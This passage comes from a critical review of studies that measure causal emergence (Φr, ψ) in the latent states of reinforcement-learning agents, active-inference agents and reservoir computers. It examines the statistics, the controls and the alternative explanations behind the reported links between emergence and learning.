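High scores are also easy to get by chance in two dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in a plane has an average absolute value of 2/π, or about 0.64, and its absolute value exceeds 0.86 about a third of the time. The six global scores have an average absolute value of 0.77. If each score came from a single comparison, values this large would not be unusual for random directions, and at least five of the six would be positive by chance about 11% of the time.

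If each score is instead an average over the 40 agents in an environment, a score of 0.99 would mean that nearly every agent scored close to 1, which random directions would practically never produce. Pigozzi and Levin must have had several scores to compare, because they report that the global scores were significantly higher than those from random projections, but they do not state how they combined the scores for the table. They also tried embeddings of up to eight dimensions, where the average size of a score from random directions is only 0.29, and describe the results as robust. That is evidence against chance, although the paper gives no figures for these embeddings.

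Even if the alignment is real, it may not be specific to Φr. The product of w and the change in e is the linear model's predicted improvement in reward from start to end. If the agent improved and the model fits at all well, the product is positive whatever the descriptors measure. Pigozzi and Levin tried to exclude shared drift by removing straight-line trends over time from both the reward and e. This helps, but it removes only steady drift, so the remaining alignment has to come from where the curves depart from a straight line.

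Pigozzi and Levin found that the scores for Φr did not differ significantly from those for five standard measures: entropy, mutual information, autocorrelation, effective dimension and the size of the activations. The scores also did not differ significantly between algorithms or between recurrent and feed-forward policies. The comparison between recurrent and feed-forward policies is hard to interpret because Pigozzi and Levin may have recorded the recurrent policies' latent before the GRU.

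A high alignment also doesn't mean that Φr rose during training. The descriptors include the spread and number of peaks, so e can move in the direction of higher reward while Φr falls. The paper doesn't report the size of Φr at any checkpoint.

### Predicting the final reward

The prediction test is more useful because it could show that Φr has practical value even if nobody knows why. Pigozzi and Levin trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each agent's final reward from measurements taken in the first fifth of training. They fitted the model on four fifths of the agents, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every agent had been in a test group. They scored the model by the rank correlation between predicted and actual rewards.

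Φr gave significantly better predictions than the best single standard measure in all six environments. When the model received all five standard measures at once, the result changed:

| Comparison | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φr against the best single measure | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Φr against all five measures together | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All five plus Φr against all five alone | 3 | 3 | 0 |

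The figures are numbers of environments. The last row is the best evidence for Φr because, in half of the environments, Φr added information that the other measures together did not.

What it added is less clear, because the test seems to have pooled all 40 agents in an environment, although they came from two algorithms and two architectures. If every SAC agent ended with a higher reward than every PPO agent, a model that could only tell the two algorithms apart would reach a rank correlation of about 0.87 without distinguishing between agents trained with the same one. The algorithm might not be hard to identify from the latent, since SB3's default networks use tanh for PPO and ReLU for SAC. A fairer test would predict the differences between seeds within each combination of algorithm and architecture, but each combination has only ten agents.

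The comparison also leaves out the most obvious predictor, early reward, which is not among the five standard measures. An agent already has a learning curve after 200,000 steps, and one with higher reward at that point may well finish with higher reward. Without early reward as a baseline, we cannot tell whether Φr predicts anything that the learning curve does not.

The first row of the table may also partly reflect the number of inputs. Φr entered the model as a set of descriptors. The paper does not specify whether each standard measure did too, or whether it entered in a simpler form, which would have given the model fewer inputs.

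Pigozzi and Levin conclude that Φr is a compact summary of several weaker signals rather than the best predictor. This is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, which tested whether Φr correlated with each standard measure within single training runs. For any pair of environment and measure, at most 6% of runs showed a significant correlation, and for most pairs the share was near 0%. A summary of several measures would normally correlate with at least some of them, though Φr could depend on them in a way that rank correlations miss.

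The figures near 0% are oddly low. At the paper's 5% significance level, about 5% of runs should pass the test by chance even if Φr is unrelated to everything else. A correction for multiple tests could explain the shortfall, but the paper does not mention one here.

This first experiment is some evidence against the concern raised by the pendulum example. If Φr mainly measured how slowly the latent changes, it should have correlated with autocorrelation within many runs, and it did not. But this result covers only changes within a run. Agents could still differ in both Φr and autocorrelation, and the prediction test depends on differences between agents.

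One of the studies that Pigozzi and Levin cite for their calculation handled slow signals more cautiously. Blackiston, Dromiack and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing non-trivial information structures in aneural biological tissues via functional connectivity*, recorded calcium signals in frog skin cells. Before calculating the mutual information between cells, they replaced each cell's signal with a measure of what could not be predicted from its own past, a step that Pigozzi and Levin do not describe.

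### Φr in an agent trained without reward

Pae's study, which appeared two months later, includes two controls that Pigozzi and Levin do not report: shuffled timesteps and untrained networks. The agent moves around a 15-by-9 grid with three zones, where observations are very noisy, moderately noisy or nearly clean. It receives no reward and learns mainly by predicting its next observation. This approach, called active inference, treats perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors.

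The agent has two latents. The fast one has 16 numbers and encodes the immediate surroundings and the previous action. The slow one has 12 numbers and uses a GRU to accumulate history. Prediction errors and a penalty on rapid changes shape the slow latent. The training signal for the agent's actions does not, because the code blocks its gradients.

Pae trained 30 agents with different seeds and recorded ten episodes from each, which gives 300 episodes per condition:

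| Latent | Average Φr |
|---|---|
| Slow latent, trained | 1.42 |
| Fast latent, trained | 0.011 |
| Slow latent, trained, timesteps shuffled | 0.009 |
| Slow latent, untrained | 2.98 |

Shuffling the timesteps removed over 99% of Φr, so the measure depends on their order and not just on the distribution of activations. The gap between the slow and fast latents is less informative because, as Pae points out, a latent with memory should score higher on a measure of temporal structure than one without.

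The main result is that the untrained agents, whose weights were random, had an average Φr about twice that of the trained agents. If Φr measured how well learning had integrated the latent, this would mean that training made the agent less integrated.

To find out what training had changed, Pae split Φr into three groups of terms:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decoupling (whole to whole) | −0.51 | +0.12 |
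| Downward causation (whole to part) | +3.41 | +1.22 |
| Terms that start from the parts | +0.14 | +0.08 |

Most of the untrained agents' high Φr came from downward causation, which fell by almost two thirds with training. Causal decoupling rose from negative to positive, but the total Φr doesn't show this because the decrease in downward causation was larger. Two latents could also have the same Φr but quite different components.

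Information normally cannot be negative, and the indices that Rosas and colleagues define never are. Pae's method, however, assigns a value to each timestep, and that value is negative when the actual next state seems less likely given the present state than it would without knowing the present state. Pae therefore warns against interpreting the change of sign as a change in the index of Rosas and colleagues. The change of sign shows only that the whole-to-whole term went from lowering the total to raising it.

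Pae's significance tests treat the 300 episodes as independent, although each network produced ten of them. The change in decoupling is still significant when we count networks instead. Average decoupling was positive in 9 of the 30 untrained networks and 22 of the 30 trained ones, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

Pae also swapped the noise levels of the noisiest and cleanest zones partway through an episode. In trained agents, decoupling hardly changed (+0.04) while downward causation fell by 0.23. In untrained agents, decoupling rose by 0.51 and downward causation fell by 1.36. Pae concludes that training stabilises decoupling (the whole-to-whole component) and leaves downward causation (the whole-to-part component) to adjust to the new conditions. But the test compares earlier and later parts of the same episodes, and Pae does not report the same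 comparison for the episodes recorded without a swap. Some of the change may therefore have happened without the swap.

The reason an untrained network has such a high Φr is unknown. A GRU with random weights carries information from step to step, which can produce slow signals that both halves share, as in the pendulum example. This may be why the slow latent scores so much higher than the fast one. Slowness explains the fall in Φr during training less well, because the penalty on rapid changes should have made the slow latent slower. Pae plans to compare the agents with artificial signals that have the same variance and autocorrelation, which would show how much of Φr comes from slowness alone.

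Pae's result does not refute Pigozzi and Levin, because Pae's agent had no reward for Φr to align with, and its slow latent is a different kind of vector from the z of a PPO or SAC agent. Pae describes the earlier paper as reporting that Φr grows with training, but Pigozzi and Levin reported alignment, which does not require growth. The result does rule out one reading of their hypothesis, that a higher Φr means a better-trained agent. It also shows that a study of Φr needs an untrained baseline, which Pigozzi and Levin may already have if the first of their 21 checkpoints came before training.

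### Changing emergence on purpose

Pigozzi and Levin did not change Φr to see whether learning changed, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results whether causal emergence drives learning. The closest experiment, by Tolle and colleagues, concerns forecasting rather than reinforcement learning.

The experiments used reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections are fixed, so training changes only the output weights. Each network had 100 units, with connections based on a map of the human brain, and had to forecast chaotic systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a simplified model of air currents. After a short run of real data, each network received its own forecasts as input for 1,000 steps.

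Tolle and colleagues used a different measure, ψ. It is the information that the forecast carries about its own next value, minus the sum of the information that each unit carries about that value. A positive ψ proves emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it, but a negative ψ is inconclusive because the sum counts information shared by several units more than once.

An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the networks' general settings over 3,000 generations. Selecting networks for accurate forecasts raised ψ, and selecting them for high ψ made the forecasts more accurate, apart from occasional short setbacks. In 4,000 networks with random settings, forecasts with a positive ψ had a median success rate above 80% in each of the six systems. Forecasts without a positive ψ usually failed in four of the systems, but some networks succeeded without it.

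Selecting for ψ is closer to an intervention than anything in Pigozzi and Levin's study, but it does not isolate the effect of emergence. The algorithm changed settings of the whole network, and those changes could have improved the forecasts and raised ψ separately. Part of the link between forecast accuracy and ψ may also come from how ψ is defined. The next state of a chaotic system such as the Lorenz attractor depends entirely on its present state, so an accurate forecast predicts its own next value well, which is what the first term of ψ measures. Φr has no such term for the quality of an agent's actions, so the same link need not exist in a policy.
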